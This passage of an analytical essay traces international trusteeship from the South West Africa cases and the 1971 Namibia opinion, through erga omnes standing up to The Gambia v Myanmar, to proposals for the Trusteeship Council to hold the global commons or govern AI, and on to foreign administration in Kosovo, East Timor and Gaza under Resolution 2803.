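The South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO), the territory's main nationalist movement, responded to the judgment by announcing that the territory's people would have to free themselves. It first fought South African forces on 26 August 1966, less than six weeks later. The ruling had removed the best argument for waiting, but it did not cause the war, since SWAPO had already been training fighters.

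African and Asian governments returned to the General Assembly, which adopted Resolution 2145 on 27 October 1966. The resolution declared that South Africa had failed in its obligations, and it ended the mandate and made the territory the UN's direct responsibility. Its preamble, as reproduced by AALCO, states that the situation had seriously deteriorated since the Court's judgment. The vote was 114 to 2, with Portugal and South Africa against and Britain, France and Malawi abstaining.

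In 1967 the Assembly created a council of eleven states to administer the territory until independence, and in 1968 it renamed the territory Namibia. South Africa refused to let the council in. The council issued travel documents and represented Namibia abroad, but South African officials still ran the courts, the police and the land office.

The Security Council declared South Africa's presence illegal in January 1970, and that July it made its first request for an advisory opinion, asking the Court what this meant for other states. By then only Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice of Britain and André Gros of France remained from the 1966 majority, and Zafrulla Khan was president. South Africa objected to Khan and two other judges because of their earlier work at the UN, but the Court let all three sit.

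### The opinion of 1971

The Court gave its opinion on 21 June 1971. It advised by thirteen votes to two that South Africa's presence was illegal and that South Africa had to withdraw at once. It advised by eleven to four that UN members had to recognize this and avoid any dealings that would imply South Africa's presence was lawful or help to maintain it, and that states outside the UN should assist the UN's action.

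The hardest question was whether the Assembly could end a mandate that had no revocation clause. The majority relied on the general rule of treaty law that one party may end a treaty when the other commits a serious breach, and held that the mandate's silence did not exclude this rule.

South Africa objected that the Assembly had been both accuser and judge. The Court replied by relying on the 1966 judgment, which South Africa had won. If, as that judgment held, the right to demand good conduct had belonged to the League and not to its members, the UN, as the League's successor, was the proper body to decide whether South Africa had met its obligations.

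The judges also declined South Africa's offer of more evidence about its aims. They held that its published laws were enough, because unequal rights based on race violated the Charter whatever the purpose. This was close to Tanaka's position five years earlier.

Fitzmaurice and Gros dissented on every point. Fitzmaurice argued that the League had never had the power to dismiss a mandatory without its consent, so it had no such power to pass on to the UN, and that the Charter generally lets the Assembly only recommend. He was right about the history, since the drafters had known about proposals for revocation and left them out. But his view meant that a mandatory could keep a territory however badly it behaved, which leaves little of the idea of a trust. The majority had a better answer on the Assembly's powers, because the Security Council had by then endorsed the end of the mandate, and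 its decisions bind UN members.

The duty not to recognize South African rule had an exception, which PastPaperHero's study guide *Advisory Opinion on Namibia* describes as protecting private rights and civil status. Other states could still accept a Namibian's birth or marriage certificate, since refusing would have hurt the people the ruling was meant to help.

### What the rulings did before independence

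South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, rejected the opinion, but it was more useful inside Namibia. Nine days after it appeared, leaders of the two largest black Lutheran churches sent Vorster an open letter that accused his government of violating human rights and called for independence. That December, contract workers began a strike that stopped much of the mining industry.

Outside governments only partly supported the opinion. In June 1975 Britain, France and the United States vetoed a Security Council arms embargo over Namibia, and in 1981 they vetoed wider sanctions. The Council did impose an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, but because of the country's domestic policies and attacks on its neighbours rather than because of Namibia.

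The refusal to recognize South African rule had a clear effect in 1978. South Africa held its own election in the territory that December, without SWAPO, and set up a local administration. No other government accepted the administration as the government of an independent state. Although South Africa could keep control by force, it could not end the dispute without the UN.

The Security Council had approved the UN's plan for a supervised election that September, but South Africa did not agree to carry it out until December 1988, ten years later, under a settlement that also sent Cuban troops home from neighbouring Angola. Sanctions, the burden of the war and the easing of the Cold War explain the timing much better than the 1971 opinion does. SWAPO won 57 percent of the vote in November 1989, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

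### A complaint after the trust had ended

Cameroon's trust case against Britain failed for a different reason. Cameroon accused Britain of breaching the trusteeship agreement by governing the Northern Cameroons as part of Nigeria, and so of influencing the 1961 plebiscite in which the north chose to join Nigeria. Cameroon sued on 30 May 1961, after the General Assembly had accepted the result and voted that the trusteeship would end on 1 June.

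Cameroon asked only for a declaration that Britain had broken the agreement, not for the territory, a new vote or money. On 2 December 1963 the Court decided by ten votes to five that it could not rule on the claim because a judgment would have no practical effect. The plebiscite would stand, Nigeria would keep the north, and Britain no longer had a trust to carry out. The majority accepted that the agreement might have let any UN member go to court in the general interest, but held that this protection would have ended with the trust.

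This reasoning is consistent with a court's role, which is to settle disputes rather than judge past conduct. But it also lets a trustee benefit from a breach that helps to end the trust, because the court will then not rule on the breach. Cameroon might have done better if it had claimed compensation, as Nauru did in 1989, although Cameroon was a neighbour and not the people under trusteeship.

### Duties owed to all states

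The Court began to move away from its 1966 position in February 1970, in a case about Barcelona Traction, a Canadian electricity company in Spain with Belgian shareholders. Belgium lost because any wrong had been done to the company, and only Canada could complain of it. But the judges added, though the case did not require it, that a state owes some duties *erga omnes*, "towards all", and that every state has a legal interest in their protection. Their examples were the bans on aggression and genocide, and protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

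Many lawyers saw the mention of racial discrimination as the Court's apology for its 1966 judgment, but it was a limited one. The Court did not need the passage to decide Belgium's claim, and elsewhere in the judgment it said that worldwide human-rights treaties did not let states protect victims regardless of their nationality.

A state with a legal interest also needs a court that can hear its case. In 1995 the Court accepted that states owe respect for self-determination to all other states. But it refused to rule on Portugal's complaint that Australia had violated the rights of the East Timorese, because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction. Ethiopia and Liberia had not faced this problem in 1966, because South Africa had agreed to Article 7.

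Treaties with a clause of that kind have proved more useful. In 2012 the Court let Belgium sue Senegal for failing to prosecute Chad's former dictator under the Convention against Torture, solely because both states were parties to it. The duty was *erga omnes partes*, owed to every party to the treaty. *The Standing of Indirectly Injured States in the Litigation of Community Interests* (Longobardo, 2021) examines the difficulties that such "indirectly injured" states face when they sue on this basis.

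The Gambia took the argument further in November 2019, when it sued Myanmar for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority of whom more than 700,000 had fled to Bangladesh. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury and that only Bangladesh, if anyone, could sue. The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022) rejected this objection. The judges held that the victims' nationality did not matter, and that the burden of refugees on Bangladesh did not remove the other parties' right to insist on compliance with the convention. The vote was 15 to 1, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026).

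Claus Kress, one of the judges, had written in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress* that a state in The Gambia's position need not prove a separate interest of its own to invoke the interest that all parties share. In 1966 the majority had held that a common interest belonged to the institution, and that each member needed a further right of its own to go to court. The Court has abandoned that requirement for treaties such as the Genocide Convention.

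On 19 November 2026 the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had held a state responsible for that crime. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the six dissenters disagreed mainly with how the majority had inferred an intent to destroy the group. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that The Gambia, although it had suffered no injury itself, could claim remedies for the Rohingya as well as a finding of breach. The Court ordered restitution, and compensation for any damage that restitution cannot repair, but left the amount of compensation to be decided later.

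If Ethiopia and Liberia brought their case under today's law, they would probably have standing. Both belonged to the treaty system, South Africa had accepted a disputes clause, and the charge was racial discrimination. After 2026 they could also argue for compensation on the inhabitants' behalf. But such a case would still need a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction, and the Court has not extended this kind of standing to every serious wrong.

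The victims also still need a government willing to bring their case. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) lists leaders of Rohingya organizations as members of The Gambia's delegation, but the Rohingya were not a party. The 57-state Organisation of Islamic Cooperation backed The Gambia, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). A people without such support may find nobody willing to pay for years of litigation.

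Winning a case does not guarantee that the losing state will comply, either. A spokeswoman for Myanmar's president called the ruling unfair the next day, according to the AFP report *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026). Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done to let the Rohingya return. If it does nothing, The Gambia can turn to the Security Council, but according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Council has never used its power to enforce a judgment of the Court. Even if Myanmar's government were willing, it would struggle to return the refugees safely, because a rebel force, the Arakan Army, now controls most of Rakhine State and has itself committed abuses against the Rohingya.

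## The Trusteeship Council since 1994 and proposals to make it trustee of the global commons

When Australia settled its case with Nauru in August 1993, the Trusteeship Council had only Palau left to supervise. The Council prepared for Palau's release at a half-hour meeting on 25 May 1994, recorded in the UN Trusteeship Council's *1705th Meeting* (1994). Its members ended the requirement to meet every year, a change the United States supported partly to save the UN money. The French delegate explained that the Council would keep its officers and rules and could meet again if necessary. The Council suspended operations that November, after Palau's release.

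### What is left of the Council

The United Nations' *Trusteeship Council* lists five members: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, the permanent members of the Security Council. The original balance of seats between administering and other states had disappeared long before 1994. Australia gave up its seat at the end of 1975, according to a letter from Malta's ambassador to the UN, *Examen du rôle du Conseil de tutelle* (Cassar, 1995). This left the United States as the only administering state, with four non-administering members.

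The Council can meet again if its president or a majority of its members decides to, or if the General Assembly or the Security Council asks. In practice it meets briefly every two years to elect a president and vice-president, and France and Britain take turns in the two posts. Other UN bodies use its chamber in New York.

The most recent of these meetings, on 12 December 2025, lasted only minutes, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *مجلس الوصاية* (2025). The chair, James Kariuki of Britain, mentioned a letter that had arrived from the Marshall Islands the previous afternoon. He proposed that the presidency consult the country's delegation about its request, which he did not describe, and adjourned the meeting.

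At the General Assembly that autumn, the Marshall Islands had pointed out that the Council was about to meet and called on the UN to acknowledge and apologize for the nuclear tests (Pacific Islands Forum, *Republic of the Marshall Islands National Statement at UNGA80*, 2025). The Trusteeship Council would be an obvious body to apologize, since it twice declined to stop the tests. But the United States, which carried them out, holds one of its five seats. The Marshallese have had more success in the Human Rights Council. According to PINA, eight Pacific states were behind the October 2026 resolution there. Five of them were once trust territories, in whole or in part.

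### Why abolition needs a Charter amendment

In 1994 the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, recommended abolishing the Trusteeship Council. This would require amending the Charter, because Article 7 names the Council as a principal organ of the UN and Chapter XIII sets out its membership and powers. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for an amendment. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it.

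UN members have amended the Charter only to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council and to adjust related voting rules. The last amendment took effect in 1973. At the May 1994 meeting, the Trusteeship Council's French president called rewriting the Charter an "onerous and useless - indeed, dangerous" exercise. He did not explain the danger, but he probably meant that even an uncontroversial deletion could reopen the dispute over the veto and permanent seats. An idle council costs little, so governments have had little reason to take that risk.

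### Plans to give the Council a new trust

Since 1991 the Council's defenders have proposed that it look after the global commons, the areas and resources outside any state's control, such as the high seas and outer space. Some plans also cover the climate and the interests of future generations.

| Plan | What the Council would hold in trust | Who would sit on it |
|---|---|---|
| Malta, 1991 and 1995 | The seas and seabed, the climate, the environment beyond national borders, and the rights of future generations | No change proposed |
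| Commission on Global Governance, 1995 | The atmosphere, outer space, the oceans beyond national jurisdiction and related life-support systems | Governments, with contributions from civil society |
| Kofi Annan, 1997 | The global environment and common areas such as the oceans, atmosphere and outer space | Governments, with links to civil society |
| António Guterres, 2021 | The interests of succeeding generations, including in the global commons | A "multi-stakeholder body", with no seats specified |

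Malta had already raised the subject in 1967, when its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, urged the UN to treat the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind". Guido de Marco, Malta's foreign minister, presided over the General Assembly in 1990 and 1991. In the *First Arvid Pardo memorial lecture* he recalls proposing the Council's new role in his closing statement as president, on 16 September 1991.

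In its 1995 letter, Malta traced the idea of trust from English law through the League's mandates to the UN's trust territories, and proposed to apply it to "new realities". Cassar argued that separate bodies dealt with the seabed, climate change and development with almost no coordination, although a change in one area affected the others. A single council could monitor the treaties and represent future generations. Malta also wanted the council to help protect people whose state had collapsed, which would have brought it closer to its original work.

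The Commission on Global Governance, an independent group of 28 public figures, published a similar plan in *Our Global Neighbourhood* (1995). Under this plan, the council would have administered environmental treaties and referred security disputes to the Security Council.

Governments discussed Malta's plan that November. According to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council Proposals Range from Disbandment to New Mandate* (1995), Italy supported it, noting that treaties on outer space, the Moon and the sea already used the idea of a common heritage. Afghanistan also wanted the Council to warn of genocide. New Zealand agreed that the UN's environmental work needed review but said Malta's plan covered only part of that work. It preferred that the Council be "quietly put to sleep forever". The UN General Assembly made no decision on the Council's future. In its resolution, *Review of the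 Role of the Trusteeship Council* (1995), it asked governments to send written comments by the following May.

In July 1997 Kofi Annan, Boutros-Ghali's successor, said that governments seemed to have decided to keep the Council, and proposed using it for the environment. Governments did not adopt the proposal. In 2004 a panel appointed by Annan recommended deleting Chapter XIII and warned the UN against returning to colonial ways of thinking. Annan supported deletion in his own reform plan in March 2005. In September 2005 the World Summit, a meeting of heads of state and government, agreed that the Council had no remaining functions and that "we should delete" the chapter, but no amendment followed.

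Guterres revived the idea in *Our Common Agenda* (2021), but his version was mainly a place for discussion. SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons* quotes his invitation to states to use the Council as "a deliberative forum to act on behalf of succeeding generations". Under his proposal, the Council could advise on the commons, public goods and global risks.

The Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, gave the Trusteeship Council no new role. Instead, a declaration on future generations annexed to the Pact took note of Guterres's plan to appoint a special envoy for them and scheduled a high-level Assembly meeting on the subject for the session that begins in 2028. The UN80 Initiative, a reform programme that Guterres launched in March 2025, has concentrated on budgets, overlapping mandates and possible mergers of agencies. The agenda for the Council's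 December 2025 meeting had no item on a new role.

### Damodaran's proposal for AI

Ramu Damodaran, a former UN official who represents the University for Peace at the UN, wants to extend the trust to artificial intelligence. Damodaran (2025), in *The Opportunity in the Storm*, describes AI as part of the global commons, a source of public goods and a means of managing global risks. He doubts that an agency of governments alone, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, could deal with it, because private companies control so much of the technology. His proposed Council would:

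- concentrate on global action and leave deliberation to the General Assembly;
- rely on academic networks to collect evidence, as the UN's climate panel does;
- expect every country to apply the agreed action at home, including through regulation;
- consult banks and private funders about the costs to poorer countries, for example where AI systems use scarce water;
- try to prevent future harm instead of correcting it afterwards.

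Damodaran is right that companies would have to take part, but he does not say whether they would have seats. If they did, they would help to supervise themselves, as the administering states did in the old Council. He also gives the Council no means of making anyone act. Article 85 of the Charter, which he quotes, places the Council under the General Assembly, which can generally only make recommendations. The atomic agency is a discouraging precedent for quick action. He calls it the immediate response to the discovery of atomic energy, but it began work in 1957, eleven years after the Assembly first took up the subject and after an earlier UN commission had failed.

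The SDG Action article sets out almost the same five points for climate change, often in the same words, so little in the design is specific to AI. The main difficulty is that AI is not a commons in the usual sense. No state owns the high seas, but companies own the leading AI models, even those they say they develop for humanity, and run them in data centres under national laws. AI can still affect everyone, as greenhouse gases from a privately owned power station do. This is a good reason for international rules, but it does not make the models common property.

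### From territories to commons

A trust over a territory was supposed to end when its people could govern themselves. The oceans have no such people, so a trust over them would be permanent. Proponents can reply that an end date mattered because foreigners were ruling people who were entitled to rule themselves, and nobody is entitled to take over the oceans. They can add that English law lets a charitable trust last forever. This is a good reply, but the Attorney General can take an English charity's trustees to court, and none of the plans gives anyone a comparable power over the Council.

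Future generations cannot petition, so someone living now has to speak for them. This can work to some extent. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of unborn generations, and Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. But such representatives have to guess what future people will want, and those people cannot correct them now. In 1928, by contrast, thousands of Samoans could sign a petition that contradicted New Zealand's account of its rule, even though the League dismissed it.

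Living people, such as islanders losing land to a rising sea, could also bring complaints. The Commission on Global Governance proposed a separate panel of five to seven independent people to hear petitions about threats to human security, but governments never created it. Damodaran, by contrast, considers it an advantage that his Council would not have to spend time listening to individual experts or organizations. But this would remove one of the few means that inhabitants of trust territories had of challenging official evidence.

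The old Council gave half its seats to states that administered no trust territory. Every state uses the atmosphere, so a council for the commons could not reserve half its seats for disinterested states. Under the present membership, the two largest emitters of carbon dioxide, China and the United States, would hold two of the five seats. Proponents can answer that elected members would dilute the power of these states, and that governments with different interests can check one another. Small island states, for example, have good reason to question large emitters.

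States have already created a trustee for one commons, the International Seabed Authority, but a state can still avoid its control. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Authority controls mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction on behalf of "mankind as a whole". The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including beyond national jurisdiction. A renewed Trusteeship Council would face the same problem with any state that refused its supervision, as the UN did with South Africa.

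Giving the Council new powers or members would also require a Charter amendment, which would be as hard to obtain as one abolishing it. SDG Action suggests that an amendment could be avoided because Article 85 refers to "areas", not "territories", and so could cover new subjects. But the article concerns trusteeship agreements, which under Article 77 can cover only territories. Guterres's advisory forum would fit the existing Charter more easily, though it would be much less than a trustee.

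Malta's argument for coordination is stronger than its analogy with trusteeship. Governments have continued to create separate bodies, most recently under the treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, which came into force in January 2026. A coordinator could usefully compare the work of these bodies without being a trustee.

### What still supervises colonies

The UN still examines colonial rule through the Special Committee on Decolonization, which the General Assembly created in 1961 to promote its declaration on colonial independence. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Inclusive Dialogue, Youth Leadership, Urgent Climate Action* (2026) lists 17 remaining non-self-governing territories, with nearly two million people:

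- **Britain:** Anguilla, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, the Falkland Islands, Gibraltar, Montserrat, Pitcairn, Saint Helena, and the Turks and Caicos Islands
- **United States:** American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands
- **France:** French Polynesia and New Caledonia
- **New Zealand:** Tokelau
- **No recognized administering power:** Western Sahara, which Spain left in 1976 and Morocco mostly controls

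The Committee hears petitioners, sends visiting missions and recommends resolutions to the Assembly. None of the four administering powers is among its 29 members, so they cannot vote against its drafts in committee, but they can ignore the resulting resolutions. Benito Wheatley, an envoy of the British Virgin Islands, thanked the Committee for a mission in 2024 but warned that the Committee could become irrelevant if the territories saw no progress by 2030, according to the Times Caribbean's *BVI Calls on UN to use good offices to fulfill mandate* (2026).

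The last territory to leave the list was East Timor, in 2002. The Committee is not responsible for all of this delay, because some territories have chosen to keep their present status. In 2013 nearly all Falkland Islands voters chose to remain British. New Caledonia rejected independence three times between 2018 and 2021, though its independence movement boycotted the last vote.

On 15 October 2026 the United States called for an end to the Committee's mandate. *United States calls for ending UN decolonization committee, citing Puerto Rico hearings* (Velez Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the American delegate, Tammy Bruce, said the Committee had "outlived its original purpose" because more than 80 former colonies had joined the UN. She also objected to the cost of its meetings and to its yearly hearings on Puerto Rico, which the Assembly had removed from the list in 1953.

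Bruce's complaints about Puerto Rico and about resolutions that repeat the same texts each year were reasonable. But the United States administers three of the territories, so it would be ending outside scrutiny of its own rule. She also defended American military activity on Guam and a US court ruling that blocked the island's planned vote on self-determination, according to PINA's *U.S targets UN decolonisation, silence may signal acceptance* (2026). The Guam governor's office accepted that the Committee's procedures could be discussed but questioned whether Guam's people should lose the forum before they had exercised self-determination.

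The Committee is legally much easier to abolish than the Trusteeship Council, because the Assembly can end its mandate with an ordinary resolution. The votes suggest few governments want to. In December 2025, according to the United Nations, the Assembly adopted a resolution on reporting about the territories by 174 votes to 2, with three abstentions. On the day Bruce spoke, an Assembly committee approved a resolution on Guam by 150 votes to 2. A Guam official said only Israel had joined the United States in voting against it.

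## Foreign administration of territories since the 1990s: Kosovo, East Timor and Gaza

The Trusteeship Council had been idle for less than five years when the United Nations began to govern territory again. In 1999 the Security Council put UN officials in charge of Kosovo and East Timor. In November 2025 it endorsed a foreign administration for Gaza under a board chaired by the American president. Lawyers call this international territorial administration, in which an international body runs some or all of a territory's government for a time.

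### A different legal basis

The UN administrations set up in Kosovo and East Timor in 1999 rested on Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council take binding measures against threats to peace, rather than on Chapter XII, the basis for trusteeship. The Security Council needed no trusteeship agreement, and the inhabitants had no right to petition the Trusteeship Council or receive its visiting missions. Each territory also kept its existing legal status. The resolution on Kosovo, a province of Serbia, reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty there but removed its power to govern the province.

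The British lawyer Ralph Wilde thinks this legal difference hides a continuity. In *International Territorial Administration* (2008), he objects to treating the administration of Kosovo and East Timor as new. The League had governed the Saar, a German coal region, from 1920 to 1935, and the UN ran western New Guinea for several months in 1962 and 1963. Wilde finds that international bodies took over territories either because governments disagreed about who should have them or because they thought the people there could not or would not govern properly. The second reason was also the usual argument for colonial trusteeship. The UN General Assembly had rejected this argument in Resolution 1514 in 1960, but Wilde argues that it returned because people assumed that an international organization, unlike a colonial power, would govern selflessly.

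Defenders reply that these administrations differ from trusteeship because they rest on consent, respond to an emergency and last a short time. Kosovo and East Timor, the two cases from 1999, support this reply to different degrees.

| | Kosovo | East Timor |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of the UN mission | All legislative and executive authority, and control of the courts | The same |
| Consent | Yugoslavia agreed after 78 days of NATO bombing; the inhabitants did not vote | Indonesia agreed, and 78.5 percent of voters had chosen independence in August 1999 |
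| Duration of UN rule | Almost nine years, from June 1999 until Kosovo declared independence in February 2008 | About two and a half years, from October 1999 to May 2002 |
| Accountability to inhabitants | An ombudsperson and later a human rights panel, neither of which could bind the mission | An appointed council with a Timorese majority, then an elected assembly; the UN administrator kept the final say |
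| Exit | No date; the mission was to continue until the Security Council decided otherwise | Independence on 20 May 2002 |

The people of East Timor had already voted for independence, and the UN was preparing the territory for it. Militias backed by the Indonesian army had destroyed most of the towns. Kosovo also faced an emergency in 1999, but there the UN later adopted a test of readiness called "standards before status". Kosovo had to improve its courts, its treatment of minorities and other matters before talks on its future status could begin. After riots killed 19 people in March 2004, the UN moved to status talks even though Kosovo had not met all the standards.

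The human rights panel in Kosovo could do little for people the mission had harmed. Displaced Roma and other families lived for years in camps on land contaminated with lead. In 2016 the panel found that the mission had violated their rights and recommended compensation, but the UN instead set up a voluntary fund for community projects.

### What Resolution 2803 authorises

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Israel's offensive killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. A ceasefire based on a 20-point plan by President Trump began in October 2025. The Security Council endorsed the plan on 17 November by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 2025).

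The text and the annexed plan are in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025). It provides for:

- a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to act as a "transitional administration" and coordinate the money for rebuilding;
- a committee of Palestinian technocrats from Gaza to run daily services under the Board's supervision;
- an International Stabilization Force with authority to use "all necessary measures" to disarm armed groups, protect civilians and help secure the borders;
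- Israeli withdrawal in stages linked to demilitarization, except from a security perimeter that Israel may keep until Gaza is "properly secure".

The Board can also organize movement in and out of Gaza and take on any additional task needed to carry out the plan. Its authority lapses on 31 December 2027 unless the Security Council acts, so a single veto could block a renewal. This differs from Kosovo, where ending the UN mission required a new decision and a single veto could therefore keep it in place.

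The Board is to govern until the Palestinian Authority, which runs parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily completed" a reform programme and can securely take back control. Under the resolution, once the Authority has carried out the reforms and rebuilding is well under way, there may at last be "a credible pathway" to self-determination and a Palestinian state, so even full compliance does not guarantee a pathway. *The Security Council as Architect?* (Southey, 2025) calls the Board a gatekeeper that decides when Palestinians are ready. However, the resolution refers to reforms in earlier American and Saudi-French proposals without naming anyone to certify them. By contrast, a commission judged Iraq against five written conditions.

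### Who controls the Board

Trump signed the Board's charter on 16 January 2026 and launched it at Davos six days later. *Full text* (Magid 2026) reproduces the version sent with the invitations. That version does not mention Gaza, and it names Trump as chairman separately from his role as the United States representative, so he could keep the post after leaving the presidency.

States can join only if the chairman invites them. They serve terms of up to three years, which he can renew, but the limit does not apply to a state that pays more than $1 billion in cash in the first year. The chairman can remove a member unless two-thirds of the members object. Each state has one vote, but majority decisions need his approval. He also selects the Executive Board, can dismiss its members and veto its decisions, and has final authority to interpret the charter. He names his own successor, and nobody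 can replace him unless he resigns or the Executive Board unanimously finds him incapable.

The Board dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it. The first such date is 31 December 2027, when its UN authority over Gaza also expires. As chairman, Trump could renew the Board on his own, but he could not extend the Security Council's authorization.

The Board of Peace has 28 member states, according to its first report to the Security Council, *Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2026). Wisdorff (2026) points out in *The Board of Peace*, a European Parliament briefing, that Israel is a member and that there is no Palestinian representative. A separate body, the Gaza Executive Board, directs policy for Gaza. The Board of Peace's *Gaza Executive Board* lists 14 people, including ministers and officials from five governments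 in the region, several Americans and an Israeli-Cypriot businessman, but no Palestinian.

Palestinians run the technocratic committee, led by Ali Shaath, a former deputy minister in the Palestinian Authority. The Board reports that the Palestinian factions approved the committee's members by consensus. According to *Welcome to the jungle*, an article from the European think tank ECFR, the committee answers to the Board's High Representative, the former Bulgarian minister Nickolay Mladenov. *Details of Trump's first decision as President of the 'Peace Council'* (2026), from the Palestinian newspaper Al-Quds, reports that the Board claimed all legislative, executive and emergency powers in Gaza in a resolution of 22 January. These are roughly the powers the UN held in Kosovo, but the UN missions there and in East Timor answered to the secretary-general and the Security Council.

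The Board must report to the Security Council in writing every six months. The American ambassador, who represents the chairman's own government, forwarded the first report to the Council, where the United States has a veto. Financial checks are also weak. Wisdorff writes that the World Bank holds the reconstruction fund as a "limited trustee" and is not responsible for how the Board spends the money. In June 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the Board would become a non-governmental organization, which critics suspect is a way to avoid scrutiny by Congress. The Board also reportedly intends to shield its members and forces from prosecution over their work in Gaza.

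### The Board's first year

In its report of 15 May 2026, the Board called Hamas's refusal to disarm the "principal obstacle". The Board and the ceasefire's guarantors had drawn up a 15-point roadmap under which Hamas would disarm in phases while Israel withdrew. Jewish Virtual Library's *15-point Roadmap to Complete the Implementation* explains that each stage must be independently verified before the next begins.

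Hamas accepted the roadmap on 30 July. Israel then became the main obstacle to the administrative part of the plan. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu insisted that Hamas disarm completely before any withdrawal, and Israeli forces expanded the area they held from 53 to 63 percent of Gaza, according to The Times of Israel's *Gaza’s Board of Peace says it is encouraged by recent conversations*. In its second report, on 17 November, the Board complained that Israel would neither let the technocratic committee enter Gaza nor approve the training and deployment of its police. The Board argued that this was effectively keeping Hamas in power, according to The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace delivers bleak update to Security Council*.

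On 29 November Israel approved a first deployment of the stabilization force. The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026) reports that the force hopes to send several hundred Moroccan soldiers to the ruins of Rafah, in southern Gaza. The decision did not cover the committee or the police, and without them the Board cannot carry out its plan to disarm Hamas. Israel's foreign ministry repeated that no reconstruction would begin until all of Gaza was demilitarized, according to JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026).

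Governments have pledged $17 billion, but the Board has collected $280 million, less than 2 percent of the pledges and about a ninth of the $2.45 billion it wants for its first six months of recovery work. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) cites local health authorities' count of 1,679 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire began and estimates that 1.36 million people, 65 percent of the population, live in tents and makeshift shelters.

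More than a year after the resolution, the Board has a charter, a committee and a claim to full governmental powers, but Hamas and the Israeli army govern Gaza. This is partly because the resolution authorises the Board to act and "calls on" the parties to cooperate, but does not specifically order Israel to admit the committee.

### Gaza and a League mandate compared

| | League mandate | Gaza under Resolution 2803 |
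|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | The inhabitants, alongside foreign traders in Class B and the Jewish national home in Palestine | "The people of Gaza", alongside the security of Israel and Egypt |
| Terms | A mandate for each territory, which the mandatory could not change without the League Council | A resolution with a 20-point plan, and a charter whose meaning the chairman decides |
| Reporting | Every year, with questions from a commission of experts | Every six months, with no expert commission |
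| Petitions | Allowed, through the mandatory | No procedure |
| Inspection | None by the Commission | Independent monitors for disarmament, but none for the Board's own conduct |
| End date | None | 31 December 2027, unless the Security Council renews |

The Board has to report twice as often as a mandatory did, but nobody is assigned to question it in detail. The Permanent Mandates Commission was weak, but it could ask South Africa how many people its bombing had killed and publish the answer. A family in Gaza with a complaint against the Board doesn't have even a petition procedure as poor as the League's. The Security Council does hear other accounts of conditions there. On 30 November the UN's humanitarian chief, speaking as a UN official and not on behalf of petitioners, told it that medical supplies waited a median of 74 days for clearance, according to Noroeste's *Israel da luz verde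 a una fuerza internacional en Gaza*.

The end date is an improvement on the mandates. In Somaliland, a deadline gave Italy a reason to prepare the inhabitants for independence, but nothing requires the Palestinian Authority to take over Gaza on the day the Board's authority ends. If the Security Council does not renew that authority, the inhabitants will lose an administration without necessarily gaining self-government, and the Israeli army could still hold most of the territory.

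The purposes can also conflict, as they did in the Palestine mandate. Under the 20-point plan, Gaza must be rebuilt for its people and must not threaten its neighbours. Berman, in *BoP official*, quotes a Board official who said that withdrawal and reconstruction would start only after full demilitarization, and that Israel would have "a very strong input" in certifying it. Israel has a legitimate interest in whether Hamas has disarmed. But if Israel also helps decide when that has happened, Gazans who have no control over Hamas may have to wait for houses until Israel is satisfied.

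### The case for the resolution

Supporters argue that without the resolution, the ceasefire would have had no agreed next step and no government would have sent troops. Wisdorff reports the view that the Board is "the only viable framework currently on the table", since nobody else offers comparable political leverage or money. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates joined the Board. *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, from the Israeli think tank JCFA, argues that linking withdrawal to demilitarization protects Israel and gives Palestinians a chance of a new government without Hamas.

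The ceasefire came before the resolution, though the resolution may have helped it last. The return of all the hostages and the increase in aid are important gains. Russia had circulated another draft that would have put the force under UN peacekeeping, but the United States could have vetoed it. The argument about troops has weakened somewhat over time, since Israel approved the first deployment inside Gaza only after a year.

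Supporters also point to Palestinian consent. Russia said the position of the Palestinian leadership in Ramallah was part of the reason it did not veto the resolution. The factions' approval of the committee and Hamas's acceptance of the roadmap are further evidence that the Board was not simply imposed. But leaders made these decisions, some of them under bombardment. When the Security Council acted, Palestinians had not elected a parliament since 2006. The resolution does not give them a vote on the arrangement, whereas the people of East Timor voted before the UN began administering the territory.

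### Trusteeship under another name?

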